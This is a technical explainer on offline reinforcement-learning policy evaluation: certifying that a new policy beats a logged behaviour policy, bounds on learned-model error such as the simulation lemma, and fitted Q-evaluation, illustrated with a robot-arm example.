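# Certifying policy improvement offline with learned models and fitted Q-evaluation

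## What would it take to certify a new policy from old data?

Offline policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision-making rule would perform, using only records collected under a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions whose effects build on one another. It is useful when testing a new rule is slow, expensive or dangerous. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that this is the case in most real applications. They contrast chess programs, which can play unlimited practice games, with experiments on patients or live systems, which are often unsafe, costly or illegal.

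Suppose a controller has run a robot arm for a year, moving parts from a bin to a tray. For every attempt, the operator has logged the sensor readings, the motor commands, and whether the part landed where it should. Engineers use this log to train a second controller, which they believe is better. Testing it on the arm could break the parts or the arm if the controller is bad. The operator therefore wants to determine from the log alone whether the new controller beats the old one, with a stated limit on the chance of being wrong. The old controller is called the behaviour policy because it produced the data, and the new one is called the candidate policy.

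### The setting and its notation

The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. At each time step t the system is in a state s_t (joint angles, the position of the part), the policy picks an action a_t (a motor command), and the system returns a reward r_t = r(s_t, a_t). The system then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution d_0. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state; π_b denotes the behaviour policy and π the candidate. One run of the system is a trajectory τ = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, …), and the dataset D holds n trajectories that π_b produced. Many methods split these into single transitions (s, a, r, s′).

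Some problems end after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. Others run on indefinitely, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 then shrinks a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent walking across a grid towards a goal that pays 1 on arrival. From a state d steps away the reward is worth γ to the power d, so shorter paths are worth more. The return of a policy is its expected total reward,

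J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ r_t ],

where E_π averages over the trajectories that π would generate. With a fixed horizon the sum stops after H steps and γ may equal 1.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) measures how much better action a is than what π would do on average in state s. The superscript b marks the same quantities for the behaviour policy, as in Q^b and A^b.

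The Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ],

where s′ comes from P(· | s, a) and a′ from π(· | s′). In words, the long-run worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. The right-hand side makes sense with any function f in place of Q^π, and the rule that turns f into that right-hand side is the Bellman operator T^π. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) rests on this fact: it estimates Q^π by repeated regression on single logged transitions, with no need for a complete trajectory of the candidate.

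Two more objects describe the mismatch between the policies. The occupancy

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a | π)

is the distribution of states and actions that π visits, with early visits counting for more; the factor 1 − γ makes it sum to one. In fixed-horizon problems there is one occupancy per time step. The importance weight of a logged trajectory,

w(τ) = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

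is the ratio between the candidate's and the behaviour policy's probability of the logged actions.

The return can now take several equivalent forms:

J(π) = E[ Q^π(s_0, a_0) ], with s_0 from d_0 and a_0 from π

J(π) = E[ r(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with (s, a) from d^π

J(π) = E_b[ w(τ) Σ_t γᵗ r_t ], with τ from π_b

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* that estimation methods differ largely in which expression they start from. FQE starts from the first expression. Simulation in a learned transition model starts from the definition of J(π). It fits an approximation of P to the data, runs the candidate policy in it, and averages the rewards of the resulting rollouts.

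All of this assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) acknowledge in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their guarantees become approximate when it does not, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for that reason. For the arm, a worn gripper would be enough to break this assumption.

### One side of the comparison is easy

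The quantity of interest is the improvement Δ = J(π) − J(π_b), and its two halves are very unequal problems.

Estimating the behaviour policy's return requires no model of the environment. Every logged trajectory is a fair sample of what π_b does, so the average of the logged total rewards estimates J(π_b). Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, recall that the same fact underlies all held-out testing of classifiers. For n independent results between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. If the arm earns 1 for a placed part and 0 for a dropped one, a thousand logged attempts are enough to estimate the old controller's success rate to within about 0.043 at 95% confidence, and a hundred thousand are enough to estimate it to within 0.0043.

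No such average exists for the candidate, because the log contains none of its trajectories. Importance weighting gets around this by multiplying each logged total by w(τ). The resulting average is correct in expectation, provided π_b sometimes takes every action that π might take. But w(τ) is a product over time steps, which can make the estimate unreliable. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin and the candidate always chooses the same action. Over 20 steps, a logged trajectory matches the candidate's choices about once in a million runs. Its weight is about a million if it matches and zero otherwise. A log of a thousand runs will therefore almost certainly yield an estimate of zero, whatever the candidate's true return. Yet that log contains about ten thousand trials of each action, which is plenty to work out the candidate's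 return.

This collapse also happens in practice. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates learned treatment policies on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. It reports an effective sample size of 0.21% after weighting, about 1/48 of the threshold the researchers had set. They turned to fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) as the least problematic method left.

Learned models and fitted Q-functions escape the product of ratios by pooling everything the log holds about a given state, however the system got there. In exchange they have to assume something about the shape of the environment or of Q^π. An identity known as the performance difference lemma, which Wang and Nargund (2021), in *CS292F Statistical Foundation of Reinforcement Learning*, present alongside the advantage function, locates the remaining difficulty:

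Δ = E[ A^b(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with (s, a) from d^π.

The old policy's log is informative about the old policy's advantages, but the average runs over the states and actions that the *new* policy would visit. If the new controller moves the arm through positions the old one never reached, the log contains no data on the terms for those positions.

### Ranking, estimating and certifying

People who evaluate policies offline make three kinds of claim, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

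Ranking means putting several candidates in order or picking the best one. Yang and colleagues describe a recommendation company that has trained many policies but can test only a few live. It needs a good shortlist and has little use for exact values. An estimator that overrates every policy by the same 0.2 would still rank them correctly, even though its forecasts would be wrong. *Offline Policy Comparison under Limited Historical Agent-Environment Interactions* (2021) builds on the point that a score only has to rise and fall with the true return.

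The standard requirement for estimating a policy's return J(π) is that the estimate Ĵ(π) satisfy |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Picking the best of several policies is sometimes easier. If all the candidates are equally good, any pick is right, even though their common value may be very hard to estimate. But no selection method can succeed on every problem with substantially less data than estimation needs. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) proves this by adding a new starting state with two actions. One ends the episode immediately with a known reward r, and the other starts the original problem under π. A method that reliably picks the better action reveals whether J(π) is above or below r. Repeating this with r set to the middle of the remaining range gives an estimate of J(π) after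 roughly log(V_max/ε) rounds, where V_max is the largest possible return. The construction is also relevant to certification, since a baseline whose return is already known plays the same part as r.

Certifying means approving a candidate because it beats the behaviour policy. A certificate at level δ is a rule, applied to the data, for which

Pr(approve π) ≤ δ whenever J(π) ≤ J(π_b).

*The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) calls such a rule δ-sound. The requirement must hold in every environment that could have produced logs under the known behaviour policy and in which the candidate is no better, including environments that differ from the real one only in places the log doesn't cover.

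The definition limits wrongful approvals but not wrongful rejections. A rule that rejects every candidate is therefore a valid certificate, so a useful rule must also approve good candidates reasonably often. It must still be able to reject them all when none qualifies. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues can return "No Solution Found", whereas a ranking always has a top entry, even when every policy on the list is worse than the one already running.

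δ is the chance that a bad policy gets approved. This is easily confused with the chance that an approved policy is bad, which can be very different. Suppose a team submits 100 candidates, 95 of them no better than the baseline, to a rule with δ = 0.05 that also approves half of the good ones. The team can expect up to about five false approvals and two or three true ones.

Related guarantees establish something slightly different from improvement over the current policy. Work on safe policy improvement, such as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), typically guarantees that the new policy's value is at least J(π_b) − ζ with probability above 1 − δ. If the allowed loss ζ is above zero, a slightly worse policy can pass. *Lecture 15* (Brunskill, 2019) sets ζ to zero, but ties still pass, so an algorithm can meet the requirement by returning the old policy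 unchanged. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, surveyed in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), measure a policy's distance from the best possible policy rather than from the current one.

The stroke registry shows that a favourable estimate can fall well short of certifying a policy. Under standard practice, FQE estimated an improvement of +0.0069 for the learned policy, with a 95% interval from +0.0001 to +0.014 and a p-value of 0.048. Adding a reward for an intermediate outcome raised the estimate to +0.0101 and lowered the p-value to 0.0002. The researchers attribute the apparent gain to confounding, which arises when the recorded state omits something that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Their interval came from the spread of the estimate across 15 splits of the data, so an error that affects all the splits alike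 does not widen it.

### The margin rule

The simplest bridge from estimates to a certificate is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose both estimates are within ε of the truth. Then J(π) is at least Ĵ(π) − ε, and J(π_b) is at most Ĵ(π_b) + ε. Subtracting,

J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) − 2ε.

If each policy's estimated value is within ε of its true value, the candidate is better whenever its estimated advantage exceeds 2ε. The threshold cannot be lower without further information, because two equally good policies have an estimated gap of 2ε when one estimate is ε too high and the other is ε too low.

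We get a certificate if each of the two error bounds fails with probability at most δ/2. Approving a candidate that is no better requires at least one bound to fail, which happens with probability at most δ. Liu and colleagues use the same arithmetic for selection. If every candidate's estimate is accurate to within ε/2, the policy with the highest estimate is within ε of the best candidate.

The two errors can differ, and the threshold is then their sum. Say the old controller placed 80% of parts in its thousand logged attempts, with an error of at most 0.043, and the new one has an estimated success rate of 88%. If the error in the new controller's estimate is at most 0.03, the threshold is 0.073 and the gap of 0.08 exceeds it. If that error could be 0.05, the threshold is 0.093 and the operator should keep the old controller. With 95% confidence in each bound, δ is 10%. More logging shrinks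 the old controller's error towards zero, so with a large dataset the threshold depends almost entirely on the error in the new controller's estimate.

Not all published deployment rules account for error in both the candidate's and the baseline's estimated performance. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a candidate replaces a vehicle's current controller once a high-confidence lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current controller's estimated performance. This is the margin rule with the baseline's error set to zero, a shortcut that is reasonable when logs are plentiful but risky when they are scarce.

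Sometimes a smaller margin is enough. If the learned model overestimates the return of both policies by the same amount, the error cancels in the difference, so we only need to bound the error of the estimated gap. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a guarantee of this form. The true improvement is at least the estimated improvement, minus one term for the error in that estimate and another for the error in imitating the behaviour policy. But it is optimistic to count on cancellation, because a model fitted to the old controller's log tends to be most accurate where the old controller went, and the two policies differ in return only because they act differently somewhere.

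### What the margin has to cover

The arithmetic is trivial, but it is hard to justify a value of ε, which has to cover every source of error in an estimate.

Part of the error in an offline estimate comes from the model or function class. The learned transition model may be unable to reproduce how a part slips in the gripper under any parameter setting, or the family of functions used for regression may not contain Q^π. This causes evaluation bias, which remains however many rollouts one averages and however often one refits the same wrong model. Thin data is a separate problem, because even a well-chosen model has to extrapolate to states that the log barely covers. Sampling noise is the random variation from having a finite number of trajectories, and it is the only part that averaging over more of the same data reliably reduces. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp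 and Fern, 2022) gives statistical variance and limited coverage as the reasons an offline comparison should come with a confidence value.

Choosing the evaluation settings and the candidate policy adds further error. Both FQE and learned models have settings that someone must choose, such as network size and learning rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which offline evaluation is supposed to tune the training algorithms but must itself be tuned by something else. The choice of candidate matters just as much. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies on the same data, each at level δ, and deploying whichever passes can raise the error rate to 2δ, and a search over policies usually involves many more than two.

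## How far can a learned transition model misjudge a policy's return?

If the operator of the robot arm evaluates the new controller by simulation, extra rollouts take almost no compute, so the main error is in the learned transition model.

### Running the candidate in a fitted model

Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning. Each logged transition supplies a state and action as the input, and the next state, the reward and whether the episode ended as the targets. When there are few states, the maximum-likelihood estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) is the share of logged visits to (s, a) that led to s′. For continuous states, engineers usually train a neural network. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two common versions. A network that outputs a single next state minimises squared error, while one that outputs a Gaussian distribution maximises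 likelihood and can also represent randomness in the environment. Another network predicts the reward if the operator has no formula for it, and a classifier predicts the chance that the episode ends. Ending an episode is equivalent to moving permanently to a state where the reward is always zero, so an error in the classifier counts as an error in P̂.

The evaluation draws a starting state, then repeatedly samples an action from the candidate policy and a next state from the model, adding the discounted reward at each step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, and stopping after 1,000 steps loses less than 0.005. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 rollouts estimate the candidate's return under the model, Ĵ(π), to within 1.4 points at 95% confidence. One fitted model can evaluate many candidates because, as Jiang and Xie note, the fit does not depend on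 the policy.

Counting can't provide estimates for a state-action pair that never occurs in the log, so the modeler has to choose a default. Luo and colleagues assign equal probability to every next state and use the lowest possible reward. A neural network always produces a prediction for such a pair, but that prediction depends on how the network extrapolates.

### An exact expression for the error

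Suppose the operator knows the reward function, so only P̂ can be wrong. Let V̂ be the candidate's value function in the model, and let (Pf)(s, a) be the average of f(s′) over next states s′ drawn from P(· | s, a).

Now run the candidate in the real environment and add up γᵗV̂(s_t) − γᵗ⁺¹V̂(s_{t+1}) over all time steps. Everything cancels except V̂(s_0), whose average is Ĵ(π). In terms of the candidate's real occupancy,

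Ĵ(π) = E[ V̂(s) − γ(PV̂)(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with (s, a) from d^π.

V̂ satisfies the Bellman equation of the model, so averaged over the candidate's actions it equals r(s, a) + γ(P̂V̂)(s, a). Substituting this, and using J(π) = E[r(s, a)] / (1 − γ), gives

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = γ/(1 − γ) · E[ ((P − P̂)V̂)(s, a) ], with (s, a) from d^π.

This equality is exact. *Minimax Model Learning* (Voloshin, Jiang and Yue, 2021) derives it with the opposite sign and an occupancy that does not sum to one. The equality implies that a modelling mistake can affect the estimated return only at state-action pairs the candidate policy visits, and only if it changes the predicted value of the next state. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel.

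*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse form of the identity, with the model's occupancy and the true value function. In both versions, the operator can compute only one of the two quantities. In the version above, V̂ can be computed from the model, but d^π depends on the real environment under a policy that nobody has run.

### The simulation lemma and its tight form

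A bound follows by replacing the unknown average with a worst case. Let ε_T be the largest L1 error of the model, meaning the sum of |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| over all next states, at any state and action. V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint of that range from V̂ leaves (P − P̂)V̂ unchanged, because both distributions sum to one, so (P − P̂)V̂ is at most ε_T / (2(1 − γ)) in size. Therefore

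|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

This is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. If the model's reward estimates are also off by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ). *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on past states, including controllers built on recurrent networks.

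If γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the model misplaces at most half a percent of the probability at each step, which would be an excellent fit for most physical systems. The bound on the error in the policy's return is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, where returns can range from 0 to 100.

Part of that number is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument charges for freshly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. With known rewards, adding up the possible loss over time gives

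|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same numbers this is 100 − 66.9 = 33.1.

| Largest one-step L1 error (γ = 0.99) | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 71.2 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, so no formula that uses only γ and ε_T can be tighter. In their case, the real system stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, while the model gives it a probability of ε_T/2 per step of slipping into a state with reward 0. The true return is 100 and the model's is 66.9. An operator should worry about the reverse case. Suppose the real gripper loses its part once in 200 steps, but the model predicts that it never does. The model then predicts a return of 100 for a controller whose true return is 66.9.

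The tighter formula helps most where both bounds are too large to be useful. In the earlier arm example, the operator could approve the new controller if the estimate of its return was off by at most 3% of the scale. Under either formula, guaranteeing an error that small requires an ε_T of at most about 0.0006.

Actual errors are often much smaller than the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a small engine-replacement problem with 200 simulated datasets at each sample size. With 25 samples per state and action, the mean error in the optimal value was 0.50 and the mean bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, the error was 0.036 and the bound was 1.02. The bound was about 28 times the error in both cases. The learned model gave the correct replacement policy every time, even with 25 samples.

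Chen and colleagues explain why returns can be easier to estimate than transition probabilities. The error depends on P̂ only through averages of a value function, and sampling noise in the individual probabilities largely cancels in such an average. Up to logarithmic factors, about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state are enough to estimate a policy's value to within ε, even when that is far too few to estimate the transition probabilities themselves. Their simpler first analysis gives a bound with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which means 100 times more data at γ = 0.99. But both results assume that the analyst can sample every state at will, whereas in logged data the old controller determined which states were sampled.

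### Why a low training loss is no guarantee

The bound in the simulation lemma depends on the model's largest error over all states and actions. The error measured in training is an average over the logged state-action pairs, which can be much smaller.

Suppose the new controller opens every run with a motor command that accounts for one in 10,000 logged steps. The model predicts that the part stays in the gripper and the run goes on to earn 100, but the part actually falls and the run earns nothing more. If the model is perfect everywhere else, its average L1 error over the log is 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 used above. The first step makes up 1 − γ = 0.01 of the new controller's occupancy, so the identity gives an error of 99 × 0.01 × (0 − 100) = −99, which means the model overestimates the return by almost its full range. Testing the model on held-out transitions from the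 same log wouldn't reveal much, because those come from the old controller too.

One remedy is to assume a limit on the mismatch. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, assume that the candidate policy visits no state-action pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. The error in the return is then at most κ times a suitably weighted average error on the data. In the example κ is 100, which is exactly enough to turn a negligible average error into an error of 99. If the candidate visits a state-action pair that never appears in the data, no finite κ exists and the bound does not apply.

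Another version of the lemma, which Luo and colleagues present, limits how much the two policies differ. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Let ε_m be the model's average KL error on the logged data and ε_π the largest KL divergence between the candidate's and the behaviour policy's action probabilities in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1,

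|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ [ √2 γ √ε_m + 2√2 √ε_π ] / (1 − γ)².

An operator can estimate the first term from the log, but the second makes the bound useless for certifying improvement. The performance difference lemma and Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far probabilities can differ at a given KL divergence, together imply that two policies this similar can differ in return by at most √(ε_π/2) / (1 − γ)². The second term is four times that, so even with a perfect model, the error bound is larger than any improvement the candidate could offer.

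### Compounding error, and what smoothness buys

When a one-step model simulates a trajectory, every prediction after the first starts from a predicted state that is slightly off from any real one. The simulated arm can drift into positions that appear nowhere in the log, where the model is least reliable. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the simulation lemma because the model can make a mistake at any of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each mistake affects every later reward, of which there are also about 1/(1 − γ).

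Lobel and Parr's overlap argument limits how wrong a predicted success rate can be for a task that ends in success or failure. If the model's next-state distributions are always within ε_T = 0.01 of the true ones in L1 distance, each pair shares at least 99.5% of its probability. After 100 steps, the predicted and true state distributions still overlap by at least 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%, so the predicted success rate could be wrong by up to 39 percentage points.

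Engineers who use models to train policies often keep simulated rollouts under ten steps for this reason, as Luo and colleagues report. Estimating a full return from such short rollouts requires a separate estimate of the rewards after the rollout ends. A multistep model takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts several future states at once, so it doesn't have to feed its predictions back in over those steps. But dynamics over many steps are harder to learn, so each prediction may be less accurate.

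L1 error is also a poor measure of model accuracy for physical systems. If the gripper moves to 10.0 mm and a deterministic model predicts 10.1 mm, the two distributions don't overlap, so the L1 error is 2, its maximum. It would be the same if the model had predicted a position across the room. Measuring the distance between the predicted and actual states fixes this, provided that nearby states lead to similar futures. A Lipschitz constant expresses that condition. If a function has constant L, the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs.

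Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a bound of this kind for deterministic systems. Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between the predicted and true next state, and let L_f, L_r and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, reward and policy. Then

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ],

provided that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. The product L_f(1 + L_π) is the most by which one step under the policy can stretch a gap between two states. Take γ = 0.99, known rewards, L_r = 1, L_π = 0.5 and a prediction error of 0.001. If gaps shrink by at least 10% a step, the bound is about 1.4 points. If they can persist without shrinking, it is about 15. If they can grow by slightly more than 1% a step, the condition fails and there is no bound at all. Contact is a problem here, because a tiny difference in the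 gripper's position can decide whether it holds the part or drops it.

If the real and learned dynamics are both smooth, with known Lipschitz constants, the model's error near a logged point can't be much larger than its error at that point. But the real system's constant is an assumption, and we can't check it from the log in regions the old controller never visited.

Timor and colleagues' bound held in all 525 configurations they tested. The median bound was about 65 times the actual error, but in the worst cases the error reached 99.9% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 would not give a valid certificate. In a separate experiment with randomly generated dynamics, ten times more data cut the reward model's squared error by a factor of nine but the transition model's by only about 22%. At that rate, halving the transition model's squared error would take roughly 500 times more data.

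### Fitting the model to the decision

Maximum likelihood scores a model on how well it predicts everything in the log, whether or not it affects the return. Dann and colleagues use the example of a robot whose camera view includes a television showing static. The static has no effect on the return, but a model with limited capacity may predict the robot less accurately because it is also fitting the static. The error identity suggests instead training the model to make (P − P̂)V̂ close to zero at the state-action pairs the candidate policy visits.

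Voloshin and colleagues turn this into a training loss. If each logged transition had a weight w(s, a) equal to the candidate's occupancy divided by the log's, the weighted average of (P̂V̂)(s, a) − V̂(s′) would give the error in the return, up to a known factor. But the correct weights are unknown, and V̂ changes with the model. So they choose a class W of possible weights and a class 𝒱 of possible value functions, and pick the model that does best against the worst combination:

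P̂ = argmin_P max_{w∈W, V∈𝒱} | E_D[ w(s, a) ( (PV)(s, a) − V(s′) ) ] |.

The error in the return is provably at most γ times the remaining worst-case loss if W contains the true weights and the value class contains the value function of every model under consideration. The weights here use the occupancy before it is scaled to sum to one. An analyst can check the condition on value functions in advance by solving each model. The true weights depend on the real environment, so the analyst has to assume that W contains them, and a certificate built on this loss depends on that assumption.

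The minimax method agrees with maximum likelihood when the model is a table of counts, but it matters when the model class is too simple to be right. In one experiment, the real system was linear with random noise and a quadratic reward, and all the available models were deterministic. Maximum likelihood recovered the correct coefficients but still misjudged the return, because even zero-mean noise changes the average of a quadratic reward. Given a rich enough class, the minimax method chose incorrect coefficients that compensated for the missing noise, and it predicted the return better. A policy optimised in that model would have been worse, so the best model for evaluating a particular policy can be a bad one for finding a new policy.

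On a cart-pole balancing task with neural-network models, the minimax loss cut the evaluation error by nearly a factor of ten compared with maximum likelihood. The reduction was much larger compared with an earlier value-aware loss, which takes account of which errors affect value but still averages them over the logged data.

Dann and colleagues seek a model that is accurate for a whole class of policies by setting up a game. One player picks the policy whose return the model misjudges most, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that error. They also show that the first player's search can be recast as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the real environment, with the model's one-step error as the reward. A policy that collects a lot of this reward visits the parts of the environment where the model is least accurate.

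One method for learning transition models replaces the maximum-likelihood loss and collects new samples in regions it identifies as difficult. In five simulated control environments, where the initial data under-represented difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits, it reduced prediction error in those regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 relative to maximum likelihood. On the pendulum, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, as the method intends. However, the maximum-likelihood model had only the original biased data, so the comparison mixes the benefit of a better loss with the benefit of better data. An operator who has only a log can't collect more samples.

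### Predicting the winner without simulating

An operator who only needs to know which controller is better may not need to simulate every movement. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* for AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must decide which ones are worth hours of computing time. Some of these agents use a language model to predict how each program would run. Lee and colleagues instead train a model, which they call a World Reward Model, on the results of real runs to pick the better of two programs directly.

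A simulated outcome contains no new evidence because it is computed from the same inputs, so a decision based on it can't beat the best possible decision from those inputs and can easily be worse. In one example, each program's record consists of one bit for success and ten irrelevant bits, and the model must describe all eleven with a single rate. The better program succeeds 80% of the time, but its irrelevant bits are usually 0. The worse one succeeds 30% of the time, and its irrelevant bits are usually 1. Maximum likelihood gives the better program a rate of about 0.16 and the worse one about 0.85, so choosing the program with the higher rate selects the worse one every time.

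A model trained on 5,000 pairs of programs picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. When neither program had appeared in training, it was right 71.5% of the time. In three programming agents, it cut the mean time per task by factors of 4.4 to 7.5, while scores rose or stayed within 0.01. Much of the advantage probably comes from the training data, since the same model scored 54.5% before training and the general-purpose models had no comparable training on pairs of programs that had been run.

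Lee and colleagues had thousands of programs with known results, whereas the arm operator's log contains the results of one controller. The operator cannot train such a predictor on a year of data from a single policy, though a company that had deployed hundreds of controllers could. The program more likely to win a comparison can also have the lower average return. Lee and colleagues compare a program that always scores 0.6 with one that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31.

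## How does fitted Q-evaluation work, and when does it go wrong?

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates the candidate policy's Q-function from the log, without simulating any trajectories. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proposed the method under that name to check from a log whether a new policy would keep quantities such as how often a car brakes within set limits. On a simulated racing car with raw pixels as its state and about 94,000 logged transitions, FQE estimated these quantities much more accurately than importance weighting did.

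### The loop

The analyst chooses a class F of functions, such as linear functions of some features or a neural network, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with any function Q_0 in F, for instance zero everywhere.
2. For every logged transition (s, a, r, s′), compute the target y = r + γ Q_{k−1}(s′, π). Here Q(s′, π) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the candidate might take in s′. If the transition ended the episode, the target is just r.
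3. Let Q_k be the function in F with the smallest sum of squared differences between Q_k(s, a) and y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the final function Q_K(s_0, π) over the starting states.

Fitted Q-evaluation uses the candidate policy only to choose the action at the next state, s′. The first action comes from the log, and because Q takes that action as an input, the regression needs no importance weight.

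Suppose the robot arm first grasps a part and then moves it, either slowly or fast. Placing the part earns a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the log contains 25 runs.

| Situation and command | Transitions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over the bin, grasp | 25 | 20 led to holding a part, 5 ended the run with nothing |
| Holding a part, move slowly | 10 | 9 placed, 1 dropped |
| Holding a part, move fast | 10 | 6 placed, 4 dropped |

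The new controller always moves slowly. With Q_0 = 0, the first targets are the rewards, so Q_1 is 0 for grasping, 0.9 for moving slowly and 0.6 for moving fast. In the second iteration, the 20 successful grasps have the target 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the 5 failed ones have 0. The average of these 25 targets is 0.648, which is the new controller's estimated return, and further iterations don't change it. The old controller's return was 0.54. FQE could use all the successful grasps, even though half of them came before a fast move, which the new controller would never make.

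Each iteration carries rewards back by one step. With a fixed horizon, one regression per step is enough, starting from the last step. With an infinite horizon, each exact update shrinks the error of the initial guess by a factor of γ, so at γ = 0.99 it takes 459 iterations to reduce the error to 1% of its original size.

Fitted Q-iteration, a closely related algorithm, looks for the best policy. It replaces Q(s′, π) in the target with the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions. If the candidate always moved fast, FQE would estimate its return at 0.432, but fitted Q-iteration would still give 0.648, the value of the best policy. Because FQE evaluates a single policy, the operator has to refit it for each new candidate, whereas one transition model can be used to evaluate all of them.

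FQE and a learned model sometimes give the same estimate. In the example, simulating the new controller in a model estimated from a table of counts would also give 0.648. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) proves more generally that if F consists of linear functions of some features, FQE gives exactly the same estimate as a fitted linear model that predicts the average features of the next state. So choosing FQE over such a model doesn't remove any modelling assumption.

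### From Bellman error to an error in the return

Any function f can serve as a guess at Q^π, and Ĵ is the average of f over starting states and the candidate's first actions. The Bellman error of f is f − T^π f, the amount by which f violates the Bellman equation at a given state and action.

The telescoping argument that gave the exact error of a transition model works here too, with f(s_t, a_t) in place of V̂(s_t). It gives

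Ĵ − J(π) = E[ (f − T^π f)(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with (s, a) from d^π.

The average runs over states and actions that the candidate visits, but the analyst only has the log. Let C be the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the candidate visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the log. An average is never larger in size than the root of the mean square, and moving a mean square from the candidate's distribution to the log's multiplies it by at most C. Therefore

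|Ĵ − J(π)| ≤ √( C · E_D[ (f − T^π f)² ] ) / (1 − γ).

When γ = 0.99 and C = 100, guaranteeing an error of at most 3 in a value that can reach 100 requires a root-mean-square Bellman error of at most 0.003.

C can be needlessly pessimistic because it allows for Bellman errors of any shape. Jiang and Xie show that only the errors that functions in F can produce need to be considered. For linear functions whose Bellman updates are also linear, the log only needs enough variation in the direction of the candidate's average feature vector. The candidate may then visit states that never appear in the log, as long as their features resemble combinations of logged ones. Duan and Wang show that the mismatch between the candidate's features and the logged features determines the accuracy of FQE in the linear setting, where no other method can do much better. The analyst can estimate this mismatch from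 the data, but its relevance depends on the linear assumption.

### The double-sampling problem

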